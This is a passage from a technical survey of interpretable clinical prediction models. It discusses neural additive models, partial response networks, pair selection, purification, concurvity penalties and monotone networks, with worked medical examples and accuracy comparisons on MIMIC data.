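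Agarwal and colleagues chose the kind of unit separately for each dataset, and used ExU units for MIMIC-II. Additive models with smoother curves can be about as accurate. Chang and colleagues fitted several additive models to the MIMIC-II records, and the AUROC was 0.834 for boosted trees, 0.834 for a method that penalises jumps and 0.828 for smooth splines, although the curves were visibly different. A dip that covers only a narrow range of blood pressure changes the ranking of very few pairs of patients, so accuracy on test patients is a poor guide to whether the dip is real.

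Smooth and jumpy curves can both be wrong. The spline curve for the PF ratio could not reproduce the drop at 332. It was distorted between 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk of patients in that range. Chang and colleagues also simulated deaths from a smooth blood-pressure curve and refitted the models. The boosted-tree models still showed an abrupt jump at 225, although the true curve had none. Chang and colleagues did not test NAMs, but ExU networks also tend to produce jumps by design, so jumps in their curves may also be false.

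Agarwal and colleagues describe a NAM's plots as an exact description of how the model computes its predictions. This is correct for smooth and jagged curves alike, but a curve can describe the model exactly and still be wrong about patients. A rise in risk that appears in several kinds of additive model is reasonably good evidence of a pattern in the data. A jump that appears in only one of them is a reason to check the records, which is how the team found the filled-in values at 332.

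### The accuracy results of 2020

The table compares the MIMIC-II results from the NAM paper with those of Chang and colleagues, who fitted some of the same models.

| Model | Agarwal and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.793 |
| NAM | 0.830 | – |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.835 | 0.834 |
| Unrestricted neural network | 0.832 | – |
| XGBoost (boosted trees with interactions) | 0.844 | 0.847 |
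| Random forest | – | 0.860 |

The MIMIC-II figures in the first column are almost certainly AUROCs, although Agarwal and colleagues write that they used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision. They label a later table in the same paper "ROC AUC". With a death rate of 12%, random guessing gives an average precision of about 0.12, so 0.79 for a logistic regression would be very surprising. In *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023) report both measures for a NAM on the successor database, MIMIC-III, with an AUROC of 0.776 but a precision-recall area of 0.323. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022) reran the NAM on MIMIC-II in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* and reported their score of 0.854 as an AUROC.

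In this comparison, the NAM scored 0.002 below the unrestricted network, a negligible difference, and 0.039 above logistic regression. This slightly understates the gap between the NAM and black-box models, because the unrestricted network was not the strongest one available. XGBoost scored 0.014 above the NAM, and Chang and colleagues' random forest scored 0.026 above their boosting machine. The NAM's score also differs more between papers (0.830 and 0.854) than it does from the boosting machine's score within one paper, probably because the papers divided the patients differently. Small differences between additive models on this dataset therefore mean very little.

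The loss of accuracy was much larger on a standard dataset of California house prices. The NAM's root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of its mistakes, was 0.562, against 0.492 for the unrestricted network. The likely reason is that latitude and longitude are separate predictors, so a NAM has to describe location as the sum of a north–south curve and an east–west curve. Its longitude curve jumped near 122.5°W and 118.5°W, roughly the positions of San Francisco and Los Angeles. But any increase at the longitude of Los Angeles applies to every district on that line, including those in the mountains hundreds of kilometres to the north. Treating the city separately would require a single function of both coordinates.

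When Radenovic and colleagues added networks for pairs of predictors to the NAM, its error on housing prices fell from 0.572 to 0.492, slightly below the 0.501 of their unrestricted network. The same change raised the AUROC for intensive-care deaths in MIMIC-II only from 0.854 to 0.864. The two measures are on different scales, so these improvements are not strictly comparable.

*Neural Additive Experts* (2026) gives each predictor several networks and mixes them according to context, so a predictor's contribution can vary between cases. A penalty on the variation among these networks pulls the model back towards a plain additive one. An analyst can then choose how much readability to give up for this flexibility.

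### Several outcomes at once

Agarwal and colleagues also built a multitask NAM, which predicts several outcomes. Each predictor has several small networks, and each outcome combines them with its own weights, so the model can use what related outcomes have in common. They tested it on six artificial tasks that shared two curves and differed in the third. With 2,500 training cases, the multitask model had a mean squared error of 0.712, compared with 1.083 for separate NAMs, and it did better in 119 of 120 comparisons.

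The gain on real data was much smaller. The team used the COMPAS records of reoffending and treated women and men as two tasks. The AUROC rose from 0.716 to 0.723 for women and from 0.735 to 0.737 for men, well within the variation between test sets. The curves were more informative. They showed that the seriousness of the charge mattered almost twice as much for women as for men. Predicted risk was lower for Black women than for Black men, but higher for white and Hispanic women than for white and Hispanic men. Men made up 81% of the data, so the single-task curves had mostly described men. Treating the sexes as separate tasks lets every other predictor interact with sex, while each plot remains an ordinary curve.

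### Neural Basis Models

A separate network for each predictor becomes expensive when there are many predictors. Radenovic and colleagues proposed the Neural Basis Model, which has one network for all of them. This network takes a single value and returns 100 outputs, h₁ to h₁₀₀, which serve as a common stock of basic curves. The curve for predictor i is a weighted mixture of them:

fᵢ(xᵢ) = aᵢ₁h₁(xᵢ) + aᵢ₂h₂(xᵢ) + … + aᵢ,₁₀₀h₁₀₀(xᵢ)

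Only the weights a are specific to each predictor. The model is still additive, and an analyst plots and reads it like a NAM. The shared network has 62,820 parameters, and each predictor adds about 100. The total for the 17 predictors of MIMIC-II is about 65,000, compared with 109,000 for a NAM. For 1,000 predictors, it would be about 164,000, compared with 6.4 million for a NAM.

The Neural Basis Model was about as accurate as the NAM, with an AUROC on MIMIC-II of 0.855 against 0.854, but its curves were much more stable. When Radenovic and colleagues trained each model 100 times on the housing data, changing only the random seed, the average standard deviation of the curves was 0.20 for the Neural Basis Model and 0.99 for the NAM. The NAM's curves diverged most where data were scarce. In the Neural Basis Model, predictors share a set of basic curves, so a predictor with few cases in some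 range uses shapes that the network learned elsewhere. This makes the plots more repeatable, which a hospital would want, but those shapes may not be right for that predictor.

Both designs give every predictor a curve, even predictors that aren't useful. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) adds a feature selection step to both. This matters for patient records with hundreds of fields, because a model with fewer curves is easier to check in full.

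### Putting uncertainty bands on the curves

An ensemble of NAMs gives a rough impression of uncertainty, but it has no built-in probabilistic interpretation. If 100 networks all tend to produce smooth curves, they may all produce the same wrong one. Several groups have therefore tried to calculate proper uncertainty bands.

Bouchiat and colleagues treat the network weights as uncertain. They start with a prior that the weights of each predictor's network are close to zero, and learn from the data how strong that prior should be for each predictor. After training, they examine how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. The faster it worsens, the more closely the data determine the curve and the narrower its uncertainty band. This method, the Laplace approximation, replaces the true distribution of plausible weights with a bell-shaped one around the best fit.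 The variance of a patient's log-odds is then the sum of the variances of the curves at that patient's values, so a doctor could see which predictor makes a prediction uncertain.

The method also switches off a predictor when the data don't support a nonzero effect, because the learned prior becomes strong enough to flatten its curve. In a simulation with one irrelevant predictor, the Bayesian version correctly fitted a flat line, while the ordinary NAM fitted a jumpy curve to the noise. On MIMIC-III, the Bayesian version gave bicarbonate a flat curve even though bicarbonate matters medically, because another measurement, the anion gap, already contained the relevant information. A flat curve therefore means that a predictor is unnecessary once the others are in the model, though it may still be related to death.

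The Bayesian version was also slightly more accurate than the ordinary NAM. On 14,960 MIMIC-III patients, its AUROC was 0.796, compared with 0.776 for the ordinary NAM and 0.806 for LightGBM, a boosted-tree black box. On a second intensive-care database, HiRID, the figures were 0.901, 0.896 and 0.907, respectively.

These bands are likely to be too narrow when two predictors in a patient's record are strongly correlated, which is when a doctor should be most careful about dividing the risk between them. To keep the calculation manageable, Bouchiat and colleagues treat the networks of different predictors as independent, so each band shows how far one curve could move while the others stay in place. If two laboratory values are strongly correlated, their curves could move a long way together in opposite directions, and neither band would include that.

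A Gaussian process, another standard way to describe uncertain curves, is a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs have similar outputs. In *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models*, Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2024) approximate one for each predictor with 100 cosine waves of preset frequencies, and the model learns only how much of each wave to use. Training becomes an ordinary logistic regression on the waves, which has no false optima to get stuck in, so repeated fits give the same curves. The model needs 100 weights per predictor instead of more than 6,000. Its AUROC was 0.851 on MIMIC-II, compared with 0.854 for the NAM, and 0.816 on MIMIC-III, compared with 0.802. Zhang and colleagues used the Gaussian process for speed and stability and did not report uncertainty bands, so a reader could easily mistake identical curves on every run for certainty.

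Other versions differ mainly in how they calculate the spread. The R package *neuralGAM* (2025) leaves dropout on after training and measures how much the curves vary as units are randomly dropped. *SoftCVI* (2024), a paper about a general method of Bayesian inference, uses an additive network as one of its test cases and draws 95% intervals for each curve. Thielmann and Kneib (2023), in *Neural Additive Models for Location Scale and Shape*, address a different kind of uncertainty. Their additive networks predict the whole distribution of an outcome, including how widely it varies, and not only its average. That would be useful for an outcome like length of stay, but it adds nothing for death within 30 days, since a single probability already describes the whole distribution.

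A 95% band should contain the true curve about 95% of the time, but nobody can check this on real patients because their true curve is unknown. Helmersson and colleagues checked it in simulations, with 200 artificial datasets for each of four known response patterns. They combined a Laplace approximation for the last layer with the spread of an ensemble. Adding the ensemble increased coverage for every pattern, so the Laplace bands alone had missed a source of error. None of the five methods they compared reached 95% coverage throughout, although theirs came closest in 11 of 12 comparisons of the total effect. The curves their networks fitted also tended to flatten at extreme values, where data were scarce. A NAM that did the same would understate the danger of a very high or very low laboratory result.

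## The partial response network: finding which pairs of predictors matter

A neural additive model cannot represent a drug that harms only patients with poor kidney function, however well the data determine its curves. Suppose the log-odds of death in four invented groups of patients are:

| | Good kidney function | Poor kidney function |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | −3 | −2 |
| Drug | −3 | 0 |

The drug does not change the risk for patients with good kidney function. For those with poor function, it adds 2 to the log-odds, which raises the risk from 12% to 50%. A sum of single curves has to add the same amount for the drug in both groups. If the four combinations of drug and kidney function are equally common, the closest such sum (by least squares on the log-odds) adds 1 for everyone who takes the drug. This sum predicts a risk of 7.6% instead of 4.7% for treated patients with good kidney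 function, and 38% instead of 50% for treated patients with poor function. More data would not correct these errors, because the model needs a term for drug and kidney function together.

The difficulty is choosing the pairs. The pneumonia data alone had 1,035, far more than anyone would inspect. In *The Partial Response Network*, Lisboa, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary neural network without restricting which joint effects it could learn, then split the trained network into parts and kept only the useful ones.

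### Splitting a trained network into terms

The team first rescales every predictor to a median of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an input of all zeros describes a patient at the median of every predictor. They then train a network in which all predictors feed the same hidden layer. Each predictor's weights have their own penalty, which grows during training if the predictor contributes little.

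Next comes functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which rewrites a function of many variables as a sum of functions of fewer variables. If L is the network's log-odds, the split is

L(x) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ φᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + terms for three or more predictors

The partial response network gets each term by setting all the other predictors to zero:

φ₀ = L(0, …, 0)

φᵢ(xᵢ) = L(0, …, xᵢ, …, 0) − φ₀

φᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = L(0, …, xᵢ, …, xⱼ, …, 0) − φᵢ(xᵢ) − φⱼ(xⱼ) − φ₀

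These terms are the partial responses. If a network has learned the drug table exactly, and the median patient takes no drug and has good kidney function, then φ₀ is −3, the drug's own term is 0, and poor kidney function contributes +1. The network's output for a treated patient with poor kidney function is 0, so the pair term is 0 − 0 − 1 + 3 = 2.

With every term included, the sum equals the network's output for every patient. A model with d predictors has 2ᵈ terms. Seven predictors give 128, of which one is the constant, 7 involve single predictors, 21 involve pairs and 99 involve three or more. The method discards those 99. Lisboa and colleagues argue that noisy data rarely give good estimates of such terms, so dropping them might improve the predictions. The shortened sum is still exact for a patient who differs from the median in at most two predictors, because the discarded terms are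 zero for that patient. For a patient who differs from the median in many predictors, as the sickest often do, the shortened sum could be far from the network's output.

Functional ANOVA can also average over the other predictors instead of fixing them at the median. The terms are then uncorrelated over the range of the predictors and their variances add up to the total, which shows what share of the variation comes from a given pair. Computing the averages takes at least 10,000 evaluations of the function in five dimensions. Limmer, Udluft and Otte (2024), in *Neural-ANOVA*, reduce this to 32 by training a network whose mixed derivative fits the data, so that the network's values at the corners of the range give the integrals. They found this practical for up to about ten predictors, and patient records usually have more. On a small dataset about the strength of concrete, with eight predictors,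 their version with pairs had an error of 0.106, against 0.071 for a neural additive model without pairs.

### Keeping a few terms and rebuilding the network

The team selects terms with the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients. Its inputs here are the partial responses instead of the original predictors:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ βᵢφᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ βᵢⱼφᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The Lasso chooses the β values that minimise the prediction loss plus λ(Σ|βᵢ| + Σ|βᵢⱼ|). The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which removes their terms from the model. A larger λ leaves fewer terms.

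The team turns the surviving terms back into a neural network using copies of the original network. For a single predictor, they disconnect every other input in the copy. The definition of φᵢ sets those inputs to zero, so the copy outputs exactly φ₀ + φᵢ. They then multiply the copy's output weights by βᵢ and remove the constant.

A pair takes slightly more work because a copy connected to predictors k and l outputs φ₀ + φₖ + φₗ + φₖₗ, which includes the single effects as well as the joint one. The team scales this copy by βₖₗ, adds two single-predictor copies scaled by (βₖ − βₖₗ) and (βₗ − βₖₗ), and removes the constants. The three pieces then add up to βₖφₖ + βₗφₗ + βₖₗφₖₗ, as the Lasso requires.

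At this point the structured network makes the same predictions as the Lasso. Training then continues, with the weights of each copy free to change, so that the remaining terms can adjust to the removal of the others. The team can then split the retrained network again and run a second Lasso to remove terms that are no longer useful.

### Results on medical and other data

Lisboa and colleagues tested the method on five public datasets. These are the AUROCs, averaged over ten random starts:

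| Dataset | Original network | Partial response network | Gradient boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, 532 women | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.897 | 0.888 |
| Breast cancer, 683 cases | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Breast cancer, 569 cases | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| German credit, 1,000 people | 0.811 | 0.813 | 0.809 | 0.806 |
| Radar signals, 351 cases | 0.946 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.991 |

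None of the differences between the partial response network and the other methods was statistically significant. But the test sets had at most 300 cases, too few to reveal a small loss of accuracy, and both breast cancer tasks are so easy that nearly any method does well.

The gain in stability is more convincing. On the diabetes data, the standard deviation of the AUROC between starts was 0.036 for the original network and 0.006 for the partial response network. The method selected the same four of the seven predictors every time (blood glucose, age, body mass index and family history) and added the number of pregnancies in four of the ten runs. On the credit data, three of the 24 predictors were enough for an AUROC of 0.789, and adding ten more raised it only to 0.813.

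There is much less evidence about pairs than about single predictors. For the medical datasets, Lisboa and colleagues describe only single-predictor curves. They demonstrated a joint effect on the Shuttle dataset, a standard benchmark with nine variables, where a model using just two of them reached an AUROC of 0.999. So the method can find a strong pair, but these results don't show that it finds the pairs that matter in patients.

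Later work from the same university focused more on clinical uses. Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards interpretable machine learning for clinical decision support*, found that the sparse model matched or beat the black-box model it was derived from. Olier, Sansom and colleagues, in *Using MLP partial responses to explain in-hospital mortality in ICU*, used partial responses to model intensive-care deaths in MIMIC-III. Their network was no more accurate than logistic regression, but its curves showed non-linear effects that the regression could not.

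### Whether a model taken from a black box is intrinsically interpretable

The partial response network starts from a black box, as LIME does, but Lisboa and colleagues then discard the black box instead of using it to make the predictions. The finished model computes the risk from the same curves and heat maps that a doctor inspects, so it meets the definition of intrinsic interpretability.

If a hospital kept the original network and used the partial responses to explain it, they would be a post-hoc explanation, unfaithful to the network because it omits the discarded terms. Lisboa and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they call their model a "fully interpretable representation of the MLP", meaning the original network. Their model omits some of that network's terms and was trained further, so it is a different model and needs its own testing.

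In *How to Open a Black Box Classifier for Tabular Data*, Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues (2023) extended the method to boosted trees and support vector machines, using both the median and the averaging forms of functional ANOVA. They also point out that the Shapley values of the log-odds (the shares that SHAP estimates) equal the partial responses. Running a post-hoc method on such a model would therefore only return what its plots already show.

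The opaque origin has one practical drawback. If the first network failed to learn that the drug is dangerous with poor kidneys, its partial response for that pair is nearly flat and the Lasso has nothing to select. A reader of the final model sees only the selected terms and cannot tell whether a missing pair is unimportant or was overlooked. The same is true of a logistic regression with hand-picked predictors, which few people would call a black box.

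### Other ways of choosing pairs

GAMI-Net (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) uses separate small networks for single predictors and for pairs. It trains the single-predictor networks first, then fits the pair networks to the residuals, the errors that remain. In the drug example, the first stage would learn that the drug adds about 1 for everyone. The residuals would be +0.5 for treated patients with poor kidneys and untreated patients with good ones, and −0.5 for the other two groups. A pair network would then learn that pattern. Yang and colleagues report accuracy competitive with the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which also adds pairs after the single curves.

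NODE-GAM, a 2022 design by Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, selects predictors while it trains. It uses decision trees trained by gradient descent. Each tree starts with a weighted mixture of all the predictors, and training gradually shifts the weight until the tree uses only one predictor, or two in the version that includes pairs.

*Higher-order Neural Additive Models* describes a design that includes every pair. Each predictor's network returns a list of numbers instead of a single one. To get the contribution of a pair, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and takes a weighted sum of the products. It doesn't have to work through the pairs one at a time, because for any numbers r₁ to r_m

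sum of all products rᵢrⱼ with i < j = ½[(Σ rᵢ)² − Σ rᵢ²]

This keeps the amount of computation small, but somebody still has to read 1,596 heat maps, one for each pair of the 57 predictors in the paper's MIMIC-III data.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that even a short list of pairs is hard to check if each heat map is irregular. A bivariate additive model has no separate curves. It is a sum of, say, 15 components, each of which is a single smooth hill or valley over two predictors:

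f(x₁, x₂) = a · exp(−½ (h₁²/λ₁ + h₂²/λ₂))

Here a is the height, negative for a valley, and h₁ and h₂ are distances from the centre along the hill's two axes. The widths λ₁ and λ₂ can differ between the two sides of the centre, so one slope can be steeper than the other. The model selects the predictors for each hill much as NODE-GAM does, and if it selects the same predictor twice, the hill becomes an ordinary curve. Because the result depends on the starting weights, Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the one with the lowest training loss.

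A three-component version that predicts survival on the Titanic is easy to read. The first component raises the odds of survival for women in first class, the second lowers them for older passengers in third class, and the third raises them by a smaller amount for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, the three contributions were 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. Adding the constant gives log-odds of −1.92, or a survival probability of about 13%.

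Koike compared models with and without pairs on the same data:

| Model | House prices (error) | Bicycle hire (error) | Diabetes (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.728 | 141.9 | 0.825 |
| EBM, single curves | 0.550 | 99.8 | 0.829 |
| NODE-GAM, single curves | 0.597 | 100.2 | 0.829 |
| Bivariate additive model, 15 components | 0.589 | 66.0 | 0.824 |
| EBM with pairs | 0.462 | 49.4 | 0.831 |
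| NODE-GAM with pairs | 0.538 | 57.6 | 0.832 |

Including pairs of predictors halves the EBM's error in predicting bicycle hire, probably because the busy hours differ between working days and weekends. For diabetes, predicted from 21 health indicators in 70,692 people, pairs add 0.002, and the 15 hills do no better than logistic regression.

The gains on hospital data are also small. In *Higher-order Neural Additive Models*, including all pairs raised the AUROC for MIMIC-III from 0.815 to 0.826, and for Support2, a dataset of 9,105 patients, from 0.815 to 0.823. NODE-GAM with pairs scored 0.816 and 0.812. (The same paper gives the EBM 0.563 on MIMIC-III, below the 0.761 of logistic regression. That is implausible, so its comparison with the EBM is best ignored.)

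A joint effect can matter in medicine even if including it barely improves the AUROC. Suppose a drug is more dangerous for patients with poor kidney function. If 1% of patients take the drug and a tenth of those have poor kidney function, the interaction affects one patient in a thousand. Leaving it out would hardly change the AUROC, but the model would badly underestimate the danger to those patients. Every method described here picks pairs by how much they improve predictions overall, so a doctor who already suspects a particular interaction should ask for that pair to be included.

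*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, April 2026) uses the idea behind the partial response network with a much stronger black box, TabPFN. TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables, and it can make predictions on a new dataset without further training. For each case, a second method hides various combinations of predictors, measures how the prediction changes, and lists the combinations that act jointly. The team then adds the combinations listed most often to an EBM as extra terms.

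They tested this on 79 datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 cases and 10 predictors, and ranked nine ways of choosing the terms, seven of them variants of their own method. When the EBM was allowed only one extra term, the main variant had an average rank of 1.82 on the regression tasks, compared with 3.56 for FAST, the EBM's usual selection method. The advantage was smaller for classification, and with five or six terms FAST had the better average rank on AUROC (4.00 against 4.11, and 3.66 against 4.00). Ranks don't measure how much accuracy a better choice of terms would gain. The choices were fairly stable. When the team used 200 samples instead of 500 to find interactions, 82% of the selected terms stayed the same, against 55% for FAST.

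The method can also select groups of three predictors. In data on used Fiat 500s, it found that price depended jointly on longitude, latitude and model type. Such a term may be real, but a single heat map cannot show it. Jia and colleagues also warn that the EBM may inherit spurious interactions from the foundation model.

### Curves beside an unrestricted network

Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, avoid choosing pairs. Their NAMformer is a transformer for tables with a small network for each predictor added beside it:

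g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_J(x_J) + G(x₁, …, x_J)

G is the transformer, which can represent any interaction. It could also represent every single-predictor effect, leaving the curves f flat and meaningless. To prevent this, the team randomly switches off terms, including G, during training, so the curves sometimes have to predict without G.

Thielmann and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each curve then comes close to E[y | xₖ], the average outcome among cases with that value of the predictor. The key assumption is that the loss is spread evenly over all the ways of switching terms off. This is a strong assumption, because the argument depends on the steps in which only one curve is left on. With nine predictors and the 10% dropout rate of their simulations, a given curve would be the only one left on about once in a billion steps.

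In simulations with nine effects and a strong interaction among all the predictors, the model recovered the true curves better than the alternatives did. The R² between the fitted and true curves was between 0.76 and 0.83, depending on how the inputs were encoded, compared with 0.51 for a neural additive model and 0.33 for an EBM. The model was also about as accurate as an ordinary transformer. On California house prices, its mean squared error was 0.173, compared with 0.184 for the transformer, 0.194 for an EBM with pairs and 0.306 for a neural additive model.

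A doctor should still be careful with these curves. E[y | xₖ] is an unadjusted average, so the heart-failure curve includes part of the effect of age, as it would if its network were trained alone. The curves also don't add up to the prediction, because G contributes an amount that nobody can interpret. In the drug example, the drug's curve would show a moderate average harm, but the fact that only patients with poor kidney function are harmed would be hidden inside G.

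### Moving an effect between a curve and a pair

Even when a model consists only of curves and heat maps, its plots are not unique. The partial response of the drug was 0, which looks harmless, and the pair term added 2 for treated patients with poor kidneys. The following terms give exactly the same four log-odds:

- a constant of −2
- −0.5 without the drug and +0.5 with it
- −1 for good kidneys and +1 for poor kidneys
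- a pair term of +0.5 for treated patients with poor kidneys and untreated patients with good ones, and −0.5 for the other two groups

Now the drug appears to raise everyone's risk. Accuracy tests cannot distinguish the two versions, because both give the same prediction for every patient. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar case in which the pair term can look like "both", "either" or "exactly one of the two" while the model's output stays the same.

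Their remedy, purification, leaves in the pair term only what no sum of single curves can explain. The algorithm works on the pair's table. It subtracts the average of each row and adds it to the row predictor's curve, does the same with the columns, and repeats until every row and column averages zero. In the first version, the pair table is

| | Good kidneys | Poor kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0 | 0 |
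| Drug | 0 | 2 |

The row averages are 0 and 1. Moving them to the drug's curve leaves 0, 0 in the top row and −1, +1 in the bottom row. The whole table now averages zero, but its columns still average −0.5 and +0.5. Moving these column averages to the kidney curve leaves +0.5, −0.5 in the top row and −0.5, +0.5 in the bottom row. Centring the two curves then gives the second version.

The averages must weight each group by how common it is, so the result depends on the population. If 90% of patients have good kidneys, whether or not they take the drug, the drug adds 0.2 in the purified curve instead of 1. Two hospitals with the same model but different patients would therefore get different plots. Lengerich and colleagues designed the algorithm for models made of steps, such as boosted trees, so the pair networks of a neural model must first be converted to a grid.

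Purification makes plots comparable, but a purified curve is easy to misread because it shows the drug's average effect, which no patient in this example experiences. The median-based split is more helpful here, since it shows directly that the drug has no effect on a patient with good kidneys. Whichever split the analyst uses, it is safer to show doctors the pair's table with both single effects added back in, because that total is the same in every version.

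### Correlated predictors that trade effects

Purification does nothing about concurvity, in which the exchange is between two single curves. Take two blood tests of kidney function, rescaled so that they have the same value x in every patient in the training data. These three models then make identical predictions for all of those patients:

| First curve | Second curve | Total when both tests are 1 | Total when the first is 1 and the second is 0 |
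|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8x₁ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.4x₁ | 0.4x₂ | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2.8x₁ | −2x₂ | 0.8 | 2.8 |

In the third model, a high second test appears to protect patients, but this is an artefact of the exchange. The last column shows that the exchange affects predictions as well as plots, because the models will give different predictions at a hospital where the two tests no longer rise and fall together.

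Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of curves gᵢ, not all zero, for which c₀ + Σ gᵢ(xᵢ) = 0 for every case in the data. Adding these curves and the constant c₀ to a fitted model does not change its predictions on those cases. Perfect concurvity can occur even when the predictors are uncorrelated. For example, a standard normal variable Z is uncorrelated with its absolute value |Z|, but a flexible curve can turn Z into |Z|.

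Siems and colleagues discourage these exchanges by adding a penalty to the training loss:

λ × average over all pairs of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))|

This measures the correlation between the predictors' contributions. In the table, the correlation is 1 for the second model and −1 for the third, so the penalty for each is the full λ. The first model has no penalty because its second curve is flat. Uncorrelated contributions cannot approximate each other, so a penalty of zero rules out concurvity.

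The team tested this on artificial data in which the outcome was equal to the first of two predictors. When the predictors were identical, an unpenalised neural additive model used both, while the penalised model used only one, and which one depended on its starting weights. When the correlation between the predictors was 0.9, the penalised model usually used the first. In the example with Z and |Z|, the penalty reduced the correlation between the two fitted contributions from 0.92 to −0.03 with little effect on accuracy.

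In all these examples, only one predictor truly mattered. But medical risk factors are often both harmful and correlated, as age and heart failure are, so their correct contributions are correlated too. If the truth were 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ and the predictors had a correlation of 0.9, the correct model would incur a penalty of 0.9λ. A model could avoid most of that penalty, with a small loss of accuracy, by giving nearly all the effect to one predictor. The other predictor's curve would then be nearly flat, making it look harmless. The penalty makes the curves more repeatable, but a flat curve in a penalised model is not evidence that the predictor has no effect.

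## Monotone networks: fixing the direction of each effect

Concurvity can give two kidney tests the curves 2.8x₁ and −2x₂, so that a bad result on the second test appears to protect the patient. If doctors know that a higher result on either test means higher risk, they can require a model that never lowers its predicted risk when either result rises. This rules out −2x₂ but still allows a fit such as 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂.

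A function f is monotone increasing in a predictor if

x ≤ x′ implies f(…, x, …) ≤ f(…, x′, …)

whenever the other predictors stay the same, whatever their values are. For a monotone decreasing function, the second inequality is reversed. A network is fully monotone if it has a fixed direction for every predictor and partially monotone if it has one only for chosen predictors. Clinical models usually need the partial kind, because doctors have no agreed direction for predictors such as sex or blood pressure. Log-odds and probability rise together, so a guarantee for one holds for the other.

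The definition allows a curve to stay flat, so a monotone network's output may not depend on a predictor at all. It also doesn't determine which patient has the higher risk when one predictor is higher and another is lower. If the model is increasing in age and heart failure, a 75-year-old with heart failure can't get a lower risk than an otherwise identical 65-year-old without it. But if only the younger patient had heart failure, either could have the higher risk.

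### Non-negative weights

Each unit in an ordinary network computes σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where σ is its activation function. If no weight is negative and σ never falls, the whole network is monotone increasing:

1. When an input rises, the weighted sum cannot fall, so the unit's output cannot fall.
2. The next layer then receives inputs that have not fallen, so the same is true of its outputs, and so on up to the prediction.

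Programmers can keep the weights non-negative without changing the training method by having the network store an unrestricted number v and use |v|, v² or e^v as the weight. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, by Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), describes sign constraints as a 30-year-old technique and gives a simple recipe for partial monotonicity. The analyst labels each predictor +1, −1 or 0. In the first layer, the weights of a +1 predictor become |w|, those of a −1 predictor become −|w|, and those of a 0 predictor stay as they are. All later layers have non-negative weights. Alternatively, the predictors labelled 0 can first pass through an unrestricted network of their own, whose outputs feed into the monotone part.

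### Why ReLU units cannot level off

A ReLU unit computes max(0, z), where z is its weighted input. As a predictor increases in a network with non-negative weights, units can switch on but never off. Each unit that switches on adds to the slope, so the slope never decreases and the curve is convex. For example, 0.05·ReLU(x − 15) + 0.1·ReLU(x − 25) has a slope of 0 below 15, 0.05 between 15 and 25, and 0.15 above 25.

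Many risk curves level off instead. Suppose that a breathing rate of 20 adds 0 to the log-odds of death and that rates of 30 and 40 both add 2, because a patient at 30 is already seriously ill. The height of a convex curve at 30 is at most the average of its heights at 20 and 40, so a network that is correct at 20 and 40 can give at most 1 at 30, where the correct value is 2. The convex fit with the smallest maximum error is a straight line with values of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which is wrong by 0.5 at all three rates.

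More units or layers do not help, because adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does applying ReLU to one. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2024) gives the example of √x, which every such network misses by at least 1/8 somewhere between 0 and 1. When Runje and Shankaranarayana fitted x³, which bends downwards below zero and upwards above it, going from 2 units to 32 brought no significant improvement. Converting the log-odds to a probability doesn't help either, because that conversion is also convex for risks below 50%, so the predicted risk cannot level off in the range where most patients are.

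### Units that level off

The traditional solution is to use sigmoid units, whose S-shaped curves are flat at both ends. With enough layers, networks of these units can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded range. But they are hard to train, because a unit on a flat part of its curve gets almost no training signal. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, by Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), adds that non-negative weights make the choice of starting values even more important.

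Runje and Shankaranarayana keep ReLU but divide each layer among three kinds of unit:

- max(0, z), which is flat on the left
- min(0, z), which is flat on the right
- z limited to the range from −1 to 1, which is flat on both sides

None of the three ever decreases, so the proof above still applies. A single unit of the second kind fits the breathing example, since 2 + min(0, 0.2(x − 30)) equals 0, 2 and 2 at the three rates. The network has no more parameters than an ordinary one, although the analyst must choose how many units of each kind to use. Runje and Shankaranarayana proved that the network can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded range. Their proof uses the third kind of unit and requires more layers as the number of predictors grows.

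Sartor and colleagues proved that the third kind is unnecessary and that four layers are enough for any number of predictors. The layers only have to alternate between units that are flat on the left and units that are flat on the right. Two such layers can already make a curve that levels off at both ends:

2 · max(0, min(0, 0.1(x − 30)) + 1)

This is 0 up to a breathing rate of 20, rises to 2 at 30 and stays at 2 after that. Replacing 0.1 with a larger number makes the rise steeper, and in the limit the rise becomes a step.

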